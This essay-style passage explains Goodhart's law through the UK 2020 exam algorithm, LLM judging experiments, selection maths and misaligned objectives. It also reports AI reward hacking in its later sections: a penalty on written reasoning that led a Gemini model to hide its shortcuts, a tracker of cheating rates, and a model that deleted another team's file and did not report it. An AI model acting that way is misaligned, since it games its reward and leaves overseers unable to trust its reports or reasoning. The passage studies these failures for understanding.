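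A chemistry class has 20 pupils, at a school where 10 per cent of past pupils got an A. If earlier exam results predict that 20 per cent of this class will get an A, and predicted 15 per cent for previous classes, the new share is 10 + (20 − 15) = 15 per cent, or three pupils. The pupil ranked fourth cannot get an A, however good her work is. If nobody at the school has ever got an A*, and the predictions for that grade have risen from 2 to 3 per cent, the new share is 1 per cent, or a fifth of a pupil, so even the best chemist in the class does not get an A*. If 5 per cent of past pupils failed and the predictions for failure have not changed, the pupil ranked last fails, even if the teacher expected a D.

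In very small classes the boards used the teachers' grades, and in slightly larger ones they gave those grades some weight. Private schools have more small classes, so more of their pupils benefited from generous teacher grades.

Ofqual had received warnings about the method. In correspondence published by Schools Week (2021), one critic wrote that pupils would be "judged on their schools' prior attainment and not on individual merit", and that recently improved schools would lose out. When the A-level results came out on 13 August, about 39 per cent of grades were lower than the teachers had proposed, most by one grade. After four days of protest, the government and Ofqual let each pupil keep the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one, as Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) records.

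Many protesters believed that the algorithm had marked down poorer pupils in particular, but the evidence is mixed. Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) found similar adjustments across socio-economic groups overall. At A and A*, the gap between teachers' grades and calculated grades was larger for better-off pupils, while at lower grades it was larger for poorer ones. These group averages don't show whether the right pupils in each group lost a grade.

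The algorithm kept the national distribution of grades stable, as Ofqual had designed it to. But that distribution would be the same if two pupils at different schools swapped grades, so it cannot show whether either pupil got the right one. For a pupil in a large class, the only evidence the algorithm used of their work since the age of 16 was their rank, which is a loss by reduction. Pupils could not have gamed the system, because their school's past results were already fixed.

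The policy that replaced Ofqual's algorithm also had drawbacks. Giving every pupil the higher of the algorithm's grade and their teacher's grade favoured those with optimistic teachers, and it meant results were no longer comparable with earlier years. Ofqual had to choose between two kinds of unfairness, but the harm from its first choice fell entirely on the pupils who lost university places.

### A language model hears an appeal

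Robodebt used one income figure, and the exam algorithm used a rank and some past results. A large language model can read a whole case file, so it might seem to avoid reducing a case to a few measures.

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) reports an experiment on this, first released in January 2025. Posner and Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal that 31 federal judges had decided in Spamann and Klöhn's experiment and 91 law students had decided in a later study. A court had convicted a military commander of aiding war crimes by supporting the army that committed them. The legal question was whether prosecutors had to prove that he had directed his help specifically towards the crimes.

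Each participant received a precedent (an earlier decision by the same appeal court) that supported either upholding the conviction or reversing it. In some versions the defendant regretted the violence and worked for reconciliation after the war, while in others he mocked the tribunal. His attitude had no bearing on the legal question. Posner and Saran ran the model 25 times on each of the four versions. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction, calculated from their reported results.

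| Version of the case | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent for conviction, sympathetic defendant | 100% | 40% | 91% |
| Precedent for conviction, unsympathetic defendant | 96% | 100% | 92% |
| Precedent for reversal, sympathetic defendant | 80% | 83% | 60% |
| Precedent for reversal, unsympathetic defendant | 72% | 88% | 61% |

GPT-4o always upheld the conviction in the first version, where most judges reversed it. Its decisions, much like the students', depended on the precedent and hardly at all on the defendant's character. Posner and Saran conclude that it applied precedent correctly, but that is too generous, since it still upheld about three-quarters of the convictions when the precedent favoured reversal. They suspect it was biased towards agreeing with the lower court. The judges' results are also odd, because the judges upheld more convictions when the precedent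 was against conviction. Some of this may be chance, as there were only 31 judges spread over four versions.

Instructions did little to change the model's approach. When Posner and Saran told GPT-4o that sympathy influences real judges and should influence it too, the model mentioned the defendant's good conduct but dismissed it as irrelevant. When they told it to decide the first version as a legal realist, it upheld the conviction every time and defended the precedent with policy arguments.

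GPT-4o could not process the full precedent and trial judgment, so it worked from summaries of them. It received the agreed facts and the lawyers' briefs in full, and these included the subtle signs of the defendant's character that Posner and Saran suggest the summaries may have removed. Among newer models that could process everything, the defendant's character affected the decisions of some but not others, and under one setting Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was harsher to the sympathetic defendant.

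### Reading everything and using one thing

In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) then gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a more ordinary case, a dispute that Klerman and Spamann had put to 61 federal judges. A court had valued the harm to a woman badly hurt in a car crash at $750,000. Under Nebraska law she would get all of it, while Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000. The judge had to decide which state's law applied.

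In half the versions the judge sat in Wyoming, where a fixed rule selects the state in which the accident happened. In the other half the judge sat in South Dakota, where a looser standard selects the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The designers took this to mean the state where both driver and passenger lived. GPT-5 chose the legally correct state in all 200 runs, while the judges did so 52 per cent of the time.

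An older model, GPT-4.1, was right in half of the cases, getting every one in South Dakota right and every one in Wyoming wrong. Posner and Saran think it may have always favoured the state where the parties lived, whatever the law required. It had the entire file, including the Wyoming rule, but in effect it decided on one fact. In the earlier notation, a system can receive all of x₁ to xₙ and still decide almost entirely on x₁. A researcher can't detect this from a list of the inputs, but can by changing one fact at a time and seeing whether the decision changes.

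GPT-5 did not have this fault, since it switched correctly between the two tests. But it did not take the result into account. The judges applied the Kansas cap in 31 per cent of cases, although the designers' reading of the law required it in 46 per cent. Posner and Saran think many of them found it unjust to deny a disfigured woman most of her compensation. The judges departed from the law more often under the South Dakota standard, which gave them more discretion. It may even have permitted these departures, in which case some of their supposed errors were legitimate. In 2019, after the judges had taken part, the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap as unconstitutional.

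A system that follows the law every time may lose something, depending on what belongs in V, the true value of the decision. If judges should apply the law as it stands, GPT-5 did better than the judges. If they should sometimes soften a rule that works badly, its perfect score is a sign of loss by reduction. Posner and Saran lean towards the second view. They argue that GPT-4o cannot have been the better judge, because it decided like law students, and few people think students are better judges than professionals.

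This argument proves less than they claim. Experienced judges can be better than students overall and still have some bad habits, such as passing harsher sentences after a football defeat, as judges in Louisiana did. Leniency towards a likeable war criminal on a point of pure law may be another. But in sentencing, which neither experiment tested, the law requires judges to consider remorse and personal history, so a model that dismissed them would be making a mistake.

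### Closeness to the average sentence

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), accepted by *Justice Quarterly*, compared sentences proposed by several language models with those of human judges. Nobody knows the correct sentence in such a case, so the researchers used the judges' average as a benchmark. Every model deviated less from that average than the judges did. The researchers see this as a sign that, with suitable instructions, models can sentence more accurately than judges.

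The result is good evidence of consistency but weaker evidence of accuracy. Suppose five judges give the same offender 10, 14, 20, 26 and 30 months. The average sentence is 20 months, and the judges differ from it by a mean of 6.4. A model that proposes 24 months differs from it by 4. But if the offender deserved 14 months, the model is off by 10 months and the judges by a mean of 7.6. A model can also match the average closely by repeating a bias that most judges share.

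The benchmark would cause more trouble as a target, because a developer who rewarded a model for staying near the average would penalise it for noticing what most judges had missed. The study was an experiment, and no defendant's sentence depended on it. The fault to watch for is therefore loss by reduction, because the average leaves out whatever made one judge's sentence better than another's.

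### Consistency, speed and cost

People who appear before courts have good reason to want more consistency. The bail research found that a defendant's chance of release in New York depended heavily on which judge heard the case. GPT-5 gave the same answer whenever the relevant facts were the same, but Posner and Saran cite tests by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme in which some older models changed their answers to identical legal questions in up to half of cases.

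Machines may also make fewer slips. In the war crimes experiment, three of the 31 judges wrote reasons that supported the opposite of the decision they recorded, while GPT-4o never did. The judges had only an hour, and a judge in a real appeal would have clerks and colleagues to catch such a mistake.

Automated decisions are clearly faster, since no team of compliance officers could have processed several hundred thousand Robodebt cases in the same time. Savings are harder to show. An agency saves on salaries at once, but wrong decisions first harm the people who receive them, and the agency may pay for them years later or never. Robodebt appeared to save money until the courts made the government pay for its errors.

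One advantage of a uniform error is that an agency can correct it everywhere once someone has found it. When the government accepted that averaging could not prove a debt, it could cancel all the debts based on averaging together. If hundreds of officials had each misjudged people's incomes in their own way, many of the victims would never have known. But the correction depends on somebody with authority looking for the error. The Commission observed that Robodebt's coded rules would stay in place until a person changed them, in a passage quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

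American courts have been cautious about AI, partly because of their early experience with risk scores, according to Ferrari, Narang and Chien (2025). Posner and Saran can imagine AI deciding minor disputes in which the rules are mechanical and widely accepted, with human judges able to review the results. Calculating a benefit from a person's actual fortnightly pay is such a task, and a computer should do it more reliably than a clerk. The Australian government would have needed the fortnightly figures to automate it safely.

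## How strong optimisation finds the errors in a score

Robodebt applied one formula to every case, but other systems compare many options and pick the one with the highest score. Even when nobody manipulates the score, the winner's score tends to be too high, and the error tends to grow with the number of options.

### Picking the best of many

Suppose a county wants to choose a programme that keeps released defendants out of trouble. The programmes' true values, V, follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 50 points and a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 10. The county cannot observe V, so it runs a short trial of each programme and gets a score M = V + e. The error e is luck, such as which defendants took part. It is unrelated to V and also normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. The table shows the average result when the county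 picks the programme with the highest score.

| Programmes tried | Winner's score | Winner's true value | True value of the best programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 10 | 71.8 | 60.9 | 65.4 |
| 100 | 85.5 | 67.7 | 75.1 |
| 1,000 | 95.8 | 72.9 | 82.4 |
| 10,000 | 104.5 | 77.2 | 88.5 |

The gap between the winner's score and its true value grows from about 11 points with 10 programmes to about 27 with 10,000. A very high score usually takes both a good programme and good luck. Since the two vary equally here, luck supplies half of the winner's lead over the average. With the variance (the square of the standard deviation) as the measure of spread, the general formula is:

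expected V = average + (M − average) × variance of V ÷ (variance of V + variance of e)

The county will be disappointed if it expects the winner to do as well in use as it did in the trial. Trying more programmes still helps, because the true value rises in every row, though by less than the score. Halving each programme's lead over the average would make the county's forecast accurate, but it would not change which programme comes first.

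### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant divide the ways in which optimising a proxy can fail into four variants:

- *Regressional:* picking high scores also picks high errors, as in the county's trials.
- *Extremal:* the search reaches extreme options, where the usual relationship between proxy and goal breaks down.
- *Causal:* someone changes the proxy directly, and the change does not carry over to the goal.
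- *Adversarial:* people with other aims make their own options score well.

If six-week programmes work better than three-week ones, a computer might recommend a 300-week programme, which would be an extremal failure. If good programmes have full attendance registers, a manager who pays people to sign the register produces a causal failure. The Texarkana contractors produced an adversarial failure by teaching the answers to the test. A longer trial would reduce the regressional problem by making e smaller, but it would not correct a padded register.

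### When rare errors are very large

The county's results rely on the normal curve, under which very large errors practically never happen. An error of 100 points, or ten standard deviations, would turn up about once in 100,000 billion billion trials. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if extreme values are rare but much more common than under the normal curve. More precisely, the chance of exceeding a value x falls more slowly than any exponential curve as x grows. *Power laws* are one heavy-tailed family. Under one power law, doubling the size of an error makes it eight times rarer, however large it was.

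Now suppose that 999 in every 1,000 trial scores are exactly right, and the other contains a clerical mistake that adds an enormous number of points. The mistakes vary so much in size that, if there are several, the score with the largest mistake wins.

| Programmes tried | Winner's true value, normal errors | Winner's true value, rare huge errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60.9 | 65.2 |
| 100 | 67.7 | 72.7 |
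| 1,000 | 72.9 | 61.9 |
| 10,000 | 77.2 | 50.0 |

With 10 programmes, there is a 1 per cent chance that at least one score contains a mistake, so the county nearly always picks the best programme. With 10,000, at least one mistake is almost certain, and the winner is no better on average than a programme chosen at random. The county does best if it tries between 100 and 200 programmes. It would have trouble predicting this, because an inspector who checked 100 of the scores would find no mistakes nine times out of ten.

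El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the effect of strict selection depends on the tail of the error. A comparison of two programmes with true values of 60 and 50 shows why. To score 100, they need errors of 40 and 50 points. The table gives the better programme's chance of reaching each score divided by the other's, for the normal error from before, an exponential error averaging 10 points, and the power law just described.

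| Score to reach | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 110 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 150 | 15,000 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 250 | 310 million | 2.7 | 1.2 |

If errors are normally distributed, the better programme's advantage keeps growing as selection gets stricter, so stricter selection keeps helping. With exponential errors, its advantage stays the same. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that in the exponential case, if the true value has an upper limit, its average among the selected options levels off. Stricter selection then stops helping but does no harm, which they call the *weak* form of Goodhart's law.

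When errors follow a power law, the advantage fades, because ten points of real value hardly matter once an option needs an error of thousands of points to win. If the true value again has an upper limit, the average value of the selected options rises at first, then falls back to the average for a random choice. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this the *strong* form, because further selection does harm.

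When the true value also has a heavy tail, the outcome depends on whether its tail or the error's is heavier. If the value's tail is heavier, the options with extreme scores are mostly extremely valuable. If the error's tail is heavier, the options with the very highest scores tend to be worse than those with slightly lower scores.

A high correlation between score and value gives less protection than one might expect. For a value with an upper limit and power-law errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that selection starts to do harm when the selected share falls below roughly

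√(1/ρ² − 1)

where ρ is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, this is about half of all options, and at 0.99 it is 14 per cent. Safely selecting the top 1 per cent would take a correlation of 0.99995, and no risk score used in court comes near that. These limits apply to an unfavourable case, however. In one of their examples where both value and error followed power laws, the harm began only at about the top one in four million.

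El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a program that recommends content. Each item is a number, and the user is happiest with items close to a number they really prefer. But the user's stated wishes drift towards whatever the program has already shown. The simulated designers tested 100,000 versions of the program on a model of the user that underestimated this drift. Test results and real satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8, yet the version with the best test result, 61,099 points, gave only 986 points of real satisfaction. Another version would have given 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not offer this toy example as strong evidence about real products, but it shows why a test on fixed data can mislead, since such a test leaves out how the program will change its users.

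### Errors that depend on the true value

In the county's trials, good and bad programmes were equally likely to be lucky. In practice, the managers of the worst programmes may have the most reason to exaggerate their results, which would make e and V related. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) worked out two such cases in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*.

In the first, value and error both follow normal curves. With the averages set to zero, and for a high cut-off m, the expected value of the options that score above m is approximately:

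expected V = m × (a + c) ÷ (a + b + 2c)

Here a is the variance of the value, b is the variance of the error, and c is their covariance, which is positive if better options tend to have errors that raise their scores. Suppose a is 4 and b is 1. If value and error are unrelated, each point added to the cut-off raises the expected value by 0.8 points. If c is 1, the gain falls to 0.71, because error makes up more of each high score. If c is −1, the gain rises to 1 point, because good options must reach a high score despite errors that lower it.

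So as long as the value varies more than the error, a link between the two changes the size of the gain but not its direction. The correlation between score and value among the selected options still falls towards zero, because their scores all fall within a narrow range. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this combination *benign*. An employer who hires only people with top test scores may find that the scores hardly predict who does well among those hired, but this doesn't show that the test was useless for hiring.

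The second case has a heavy-tailed error that tends to be largest for the worst options. As selection gets stricter, the expected value approaches its minimum, which is worse than a random choice. In this example, the expected value falls faster with a lighter tail, because only the very worst options can then produce errors big enough to matter. Doubling the cut-off divides the expected value by 4 under one tail and by 8 under a lighter one.

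Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed this case to show what is possible, and they do not say how common it is. But the case means an agency cannot judge a score by the tail of its errors alone. It would also have to know which options the large errors favour. Large errors are rare, so an agency will seldom have enough of them to find out.

### Objectives that omit something people value

All these results concern a score that measures the whole of V with some error, but many proxies measure only part of V. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) proves how bad the outcome can be if a machine optimises such a proxy without limit.

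In one of their examples, a website ranks posts for its users. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and total value is the sum of the four. Users' attention and the space on the page are limited, so the squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100. Well-being and diversity are hard to measure, so the designer tells the system to raise only revenue and engagement. The table shows one path the system could take if no quantity can fall below zero.

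| | Start | Partway | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising revenue | 1 | 5 | 7.07 |
| Quality of engagement | 3 | 5 | 7.07 |
| Diversity of content | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Well-being of the community | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| System's objective | 4 | 10 | 14.14 |
| Total value | 17 | 20 | 14.14 |

At first the system does some good, because revenue and engagement start out low. Later it takes attention and space away from diversity and well-being to gain a little more revenue and engagement. The objective rises throughout, so it can't be used to tell when to stop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same early improvement and later decline whichever two of the four quantities they put into the objective.

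Their theorem covers any number of valued attributes. It makes these assumptions:

- People value every attribute, and more of any one is better.
- The attributes draw on shared resources, so beyond some point more of one means less of another.
- The objective includes only some of the attributes, and nobody changes it.
- The machine raises the objective as far as it will go.
- Going too far in any direction is either impossible or bad overall, for instance because each further gain is worth less and costs more.
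- At least one omitted attribute can fall very low.

Under these assumptions, the machine will push total value below any given level, however low, if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds whichever attributes the designer includes and whatever route the machine takes. Suppose that well-being can fall below zero and that each unit lost does twice as much harm as the one before. Losing 10 units then does 1,023 times as much harm as losing the first, and losing 20 does more than a million times as much. Extra revenue cannot make up for this harm, because each additional unit of revenue is worth less than the one before.

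The theorem involves the same competition for shared resources as the multitask problem, but in the multitask problem the employer can choose a weak bonus or none. The theorem assumes a machine that never reduces its effort. It therefore poorly describes a police force with a target, because officers get tired, care about other things and answer to people who can change the target. The more capable and less supervised the optimiser is, the better the theorem fits.

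Each assumption also suggests a remedy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that if the machine leaves every omitted attribute unchanged, each gain in the objective is a real gain. They expect that condition to be hard to meet, because the list of things to leave alone is long and partly unknown. People can also change the objective at regular intervals as they see what is getting worse. In the model, this can produce value even under pessimistic assumptions about how the machine behaves between changes. On the website, a designer who looked at the partway column could add diversity and well-being to the objective before they collapsed.

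### A poor proxy and a limited optimiser

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, asked how much a designer would have to tell a very capable system to make its objective safe. They considered objectives that reward outcomes regardless of how the system achieves them.

One of their examples is a program that maintains the software of an electricity grid. The company rewards it for reducing outages and for passing regular simulation tests. Most outages happen because safety equipment shuts down part of the grid when a sensor reading is too high. The program raises the permitted readings to reduce shutdowns and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. Both measures improve while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. A clumsy program, or one that acted at random, would be unlikely to cause this because it would struggle to get any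 change accepted.

The company could forbid both tricks once it had thought of them, but there are too many others to list. Marklund and colleagues put a lower bound on the information a safe objective must contain. The bound grows with the information needed to identify one safe outcome multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the designer has to specify before one of them turns out to be achievable. For a coding program, they suggest this could mean terabytes of data multiplied by millions or billions.

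That bound assumes that the system can infer nothing about similar outcomes from knowing that one is safe, which is unrealistic. A second version groups similar outcomes together and gives a smaller bound. Marklund and colleagues argue that it would still be impractically large, but they do so partly by example. The theorem does not establish how well a real system can generalise from the cases people show it, which is the main question.

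Their other main result, which they call *Goldilocks' Law*, is more encouraging. However little information the designer can convey, there is some proxy and some level of optimisation pressure at which the system does better than it would without guidance. A limited system pursuing a crude objective can therefore be useful even when a much stronger one with the same objective would be dangerous. Similarly, the county with rare huge errors gained by trying 100 programmes and lost by trying 10,000. The result shows only that a good level exists, and finding it would require a separate way of measuring true value.

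### Training on one reward

This matters for AI because developers train many systems by *reinforcement learning*, in which a computer scores what the system does and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In one common method, a language model writes several answers to the same question. The computer compares each answer's score, or *reward*, with the group's average, then adjusts the model to make answers like the above-average ones more likely and answers like the below-average ones less likely. Training repeats this thousands or millions of times, so it searches a vast number of possible answers.

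The reward is always a proxy for what the designers want. It may come from a program that checks whether software passes its tests, or from a *reward model*, a second AI system trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. *Reward hacking* is when an AI system gets a high reward by means its designers did not want. For example, a coding model can rewrite a test that its software fails.

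In the 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano expected machine learning to make people much better at reaching goals they could measure, and to help less with goals they could not. For example, it might help more with reducing reported crime than with preventing crime. In his scenario, better policing at first lowers complaints and makes the public feel safer. Later, these measures improve mostly because authorities hide failures, suppress complaints and give people a false sense of security. No single disaster reveals the change, and people gradually lose the ability to correct it.

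Christiano's scenario goes further than the $49 thefts in Washington. It requires either systems that can also distort the separate records outsiders use to check official figures, or a public that has stopped consulting those records. The scenario is a forecast, and no measurements support it.

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton published narrower measurements in *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*. They used one large reward model in place of real human preferences and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then optimised language models against the smaller ones. The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. The large model's score peaked higher when the small model was bigger. These experiments used models that are now very old, and the large reward model was only a substitute for human judgement, so the results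 are useful mainly as an early demonstration that the curve from the theory also appears in training.

### A legal model that stopped answering

In a more recent experiment, *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) used a deliberately bad reward to train Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on yes-or-no legal questions. The reward depended on citations, legal jargon and length, and did not depend on whether the answer was right. They then tested the model on 320 new questions.

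| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Questions with a properly stated answer | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct, among properly stated answers | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per response | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Words per response | 107 | 193 |

The model had been no better than chance to begin with, so it had little legal skill to lose. Accuracy fell because the model stopped giving a clear yes or no. When it did give one, it seemed to be right at least as often as before, but this is based on about 35 responses, which is too few to be sure.

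Sahoo and Shenk describe the result as strategic abstention. They prove that, under their reward, a model that never commits to an answer scores at least as well as one that does, if both write equally long and ornate text. But there is a simpler explanation, which they acknowledge: many responses probably ran out of room before they reached the answer. The instructions asked for the answer in the last line, and each response could contain at most 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). The reward kept rising up to about 308 words, more than would fit, and responses averaged 250 tokens in the second half of training. Sahoo and Shenk did not run a test with a higher limit, which would show whether the model had learned to avoid answering.

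Either way, the result fits the theorem about omitted attributes. The 256 tokens are a shared resource, and the reward left out the answer, which people value. A bare "Answer: Yes" scored about −1.1 under Sahoo and Shenk's reward, while the trained model's responses averaged about 1.0. Correctness would have had to add more than 2 points for a short correct answer to compete.

Two checks that might have caught the problem failed. Sahoo and Shenk built a warning score to detect responses that look more lawyerly than they are. Because it depended mostly on length, which was also part of the reward, almost every response had nearly the same score after training. Their second check tested whether citations had a plausible form. In a smaller sample, all 12 case names the trained model produced passed, including "Boxx v. Long", which appeared five times. Only a search of a case database could show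 whether the cases exist.

This was one training run on one small model, and nobody would build a legal product with a reward that ignores correctness. The experiment shows how the failure can happen, but not how often it happens under the more careful rewards that developers use.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of reward hacking. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had mistakenly affected a model's written reasoning. The model could avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them.

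According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words connected with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning during training. Yet features of its solutions that tend to go with hacking became 26 per cent more frequent. Over the same period, the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

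If the 26 per cent rise applies to the shortcuts themselves, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number the model did not mention rose from about 11 to 46. Anyone who judged the run by the model's written reasoning would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

Google also examined a comparable run in which whatever applied the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall. The run was small and no Gemini product came out of it, so the percentages may not carry over to larger models. The features Google used to recognise hacking are also a proxy, but they are a better guide to what the model was doing than the wording of its reasoning, because the model did not have to change them to avoid the penalty. Dragan and Popa give the episode as an example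 of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

### How often current models cheat

Rates of reward hacking now differ widely between models. In December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched a public tracker that tests models in 25 scenarios across 11 simulated environments, with five runs of each variant. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hacked its reward in 0.8 per cent of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

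In one scenario, a model had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. The amount of free space accurately measured part of the task but did not count the other team's loss.

The low rates are evidence against reading the theorems to mean that a more capable system must always exploit its objective more. GPT-6.2 Astra is among the strongest models available, yet it hacked least. The theorems assume a fixed objective that nobody corrects, whereas developers keep finding hacks and changing the training to discourage them. The tracker cannot measure kinds of hacking that its scenarios do not cover. Its rates are also public, which gives developers a reason to train their models to do well on similar scenarios. An outsider will find it hard to tell whether a model has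 stopped cheating or has learned to recognise tests.

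## Ways of limiting the distortion

Gray Swan could make its tracker harder to prepare for by replacing the scenarios every month. This would reduce loss by optimisation, but the new scenarios might still leave out the most harmful kinds of cheating. Adding more measures makes a score more complete but gives people more figures to manipulate. An agency therefore has to work out which kind of loss it has before choosing a remedy.

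### A label closer to the construct

The most direct way to limit loss by reduction is to predict something closer to what one cares about. The relabelled health score, which removed most of the racial gap, is the best evidence that this can work.

A county could do the same for danger by predicting only arrests for violence, so that a shoplifter no longer counts as dangerous. But if 1,000 of 5,000 released defendants were arrested again, perhaps only 100 would be arrested for violence, which would leave the developer a tenth as many arrests to learn from. The scores may contain less systematic error but more random error, and they would still depend on whom the police arrest.

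A good measure can also become less accurate once decisions depend on it. If patients get a dedicated nurse based on how many diagnoses they have, a doctor who wants help for a patient has a reason to record an extra diagnosis.

### Several measures and their weights

A second measure can restore something the first left out and make the first harder to exploit. For example, a hospital that sends patients home early to shorten waits may do worse on a measure of readmissions. The 2025 drug amendment also adds a second consideration by using a courier's role to limit how much the drug's weight can count.

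Somebody then has to decide how much each measure matters. Take two pretrial agencies:

| | Released defendants arrested again | Defendants held in jail |
|---|---|---|
| Agency A | 10% | 20% |
| Agency B | 6% | 40% |

If a percentage point of arrests counts the same as a percentage point of jailing, agency A does better, with 30 penalty points to agency B's 46. If arrests count six times as much, agency B does better, with 76 points to agency A's 80. The county can't tell from the records which weighting is right. Once it has fixed the weights, the total is a single target again, and an agency can improve its total by working on whichever part is easiest to change.

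Statisticians can derive weights from the data instead of choosing them. The *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, which merges many tests of AI models into one score, does this with item response theory. This method places models and tests on the same scale, so it can compare models that took different tests. It avoids arbitrary weights, but the score mostly reflects what the tests have in common, so a rare and dangerous skill that appears in only one test would hardly change the score.

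### Fairness metrics as proxies

Developers often measure a system's fairness as well as its accuracy. *Demographic parity* requires a system to select the same share of people from each group. *Equalised odds* requires it to make each kind of mistake at the same rate in each group. Developers can train a system to be as accurate as possible while meeting one of these conditions.

Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022) argue in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* that anyone who designs an algorithm to satisfy a fairness metric assumes that the metric is an exception to Goodhart's law. But they think fairness metrics are especially vulnerable to it, because each one is a simple stand-in for a complicated moral idea.

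One example is a test for a deadly disease whose treatment has severe side effects. Suppose the test finds 90 per cent of the sick people in group A and 70 per cent in group B, and wrongly identifies 10 per cent of the healthy people in each group as sick. If nobody can improve the test for group B, the hospital can still equalise the error rates by making the test less accurate for group A. It ignores the results for a quarter of group A's patients, chosen by lottery, and treats a random one in ten of them. The hospital then treats 70 per cent of the sick people and 10 per cent of the healthy people in each group. Of every 100 sick people in group A, 20 more go untreated, and nobody in group B is better off.

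Before anyone optimised the metric, a gap of zero would have suggested that the test worked about equally well for both groups, but afterwards it may only show that the hospital has made results worse for the group that had the better ones. Philosophers raise this problem as the *levelling-down objection* to equality.

Demographic parity can do harm too. If people in one group have more of the disease because they cannot get good food, equal treatment rates would leave more of the people who need treatment without it. Weerts and colleagues still see some use for fairness metrics. When biased managers have marked down everyone in one group by about the same amount, a lower pass mark for that group corrects the error directly. So a developer has to know what caused a gap before closing it, which the metric does not show. Their examples are deliberately simple and do not show how often real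 systems level down.

### Secret and changing measures

People cannot easily work towards a measure they cannot predict. If a police chief can count how an officer divides ten hours between cases and the neighbourhood, the chief can toss a coin at the end of the week to decide which to pay for. An officer who spends all ten hours on cases is paid for either ten hours or none, while one who spends five on each is always paid for five. The average pay is the same, so an officer who dislikes risk will split the time evenly, as the chief wanted.

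Keeping secret which measures will count reduces the harm done when people optimise for them, but only among things that can be measured. It also makes pay less certain for anyone who specialises for a good reason. In court, secrecy conflicts with fairness because a defendant like Eric Loomis cannot challenge a method that is hidden from him.

An agency can publish a measure and replace it when it starts to fail, as the British government did in 2008 when it revised its police target to concentrate on serious offences. Replacing the measure helps because people need time to learn how to exploit a new one. But after each change, officials can no longer compare the new figures with those from earlier years.

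### Outside audits

An audit addresses false reporting, which is only one kind of loss caused by optimising for a measure. The Ernst & Ernst audit of thefts in Washington found that most errors ran in the same direction, which the police department's totals could not have shown. Audits also have to be kept up, and Washington dissolved its own review unit in 2013.

Auditors check whether a figure is accurate, but an accurate figure can still be the wrong one to pursue. An auditor who checked every reprimand English police gave to children might have confirmed the total without asking whether the children should have received them. Tougher checks can also make false reports more common, as in the model by Gibilisco and Horz. An agency should therefore judge an audit by what it finds in the underlying cases, such as victims' own accounts, and not by changes in the official figure.

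### Optimising less hard

In the earlier example, a county tested 10,000 programmes, and the scores contained rare clerical mistakes. Choosing the programme with the highest score worked no better than choosing one at random. The county could instead choose at random among the highest scorers. The table extends the example, with average true values rounded to the nearest point.

| How the county chooses from 10,000 programmes | True value, normal errors | True value, rare huge errors |
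|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 77 | 50 |
| Random choice from the top 20 | 72 | 67 |
| Random choice from the top 100 | 69 | 74 |
| Random choice from the top 1,000 | 62 | 67 |

About ten of the 10,000 scores contain a huge mistake. These fill roughly the top ten places but make up only a tenth of the top 100, so a random choice from the top 100 will usually avoid them. If the errors are normally distributed, the county loses about 8 points by choosing this way instead of taking the top score. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed this kind of choice for AI systems in 2016 and called a system that uses it a *quantilizer*. Choosing at random from the top 1 per cent makes any option at most 100 times as likely as it would be in a draw from the whole list. This limits the danger only if harmful options are rare enough in the whole list.

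Random choice is harder to defend when the options are people. Weerts and colleagues point out that two identical applicants may get different decisions, and that nobody can give the rejected one a reason. Limiting the lottery to borderline cases helps less than it seems to, because a badly calibrated score may not identify which cases are really borderline.

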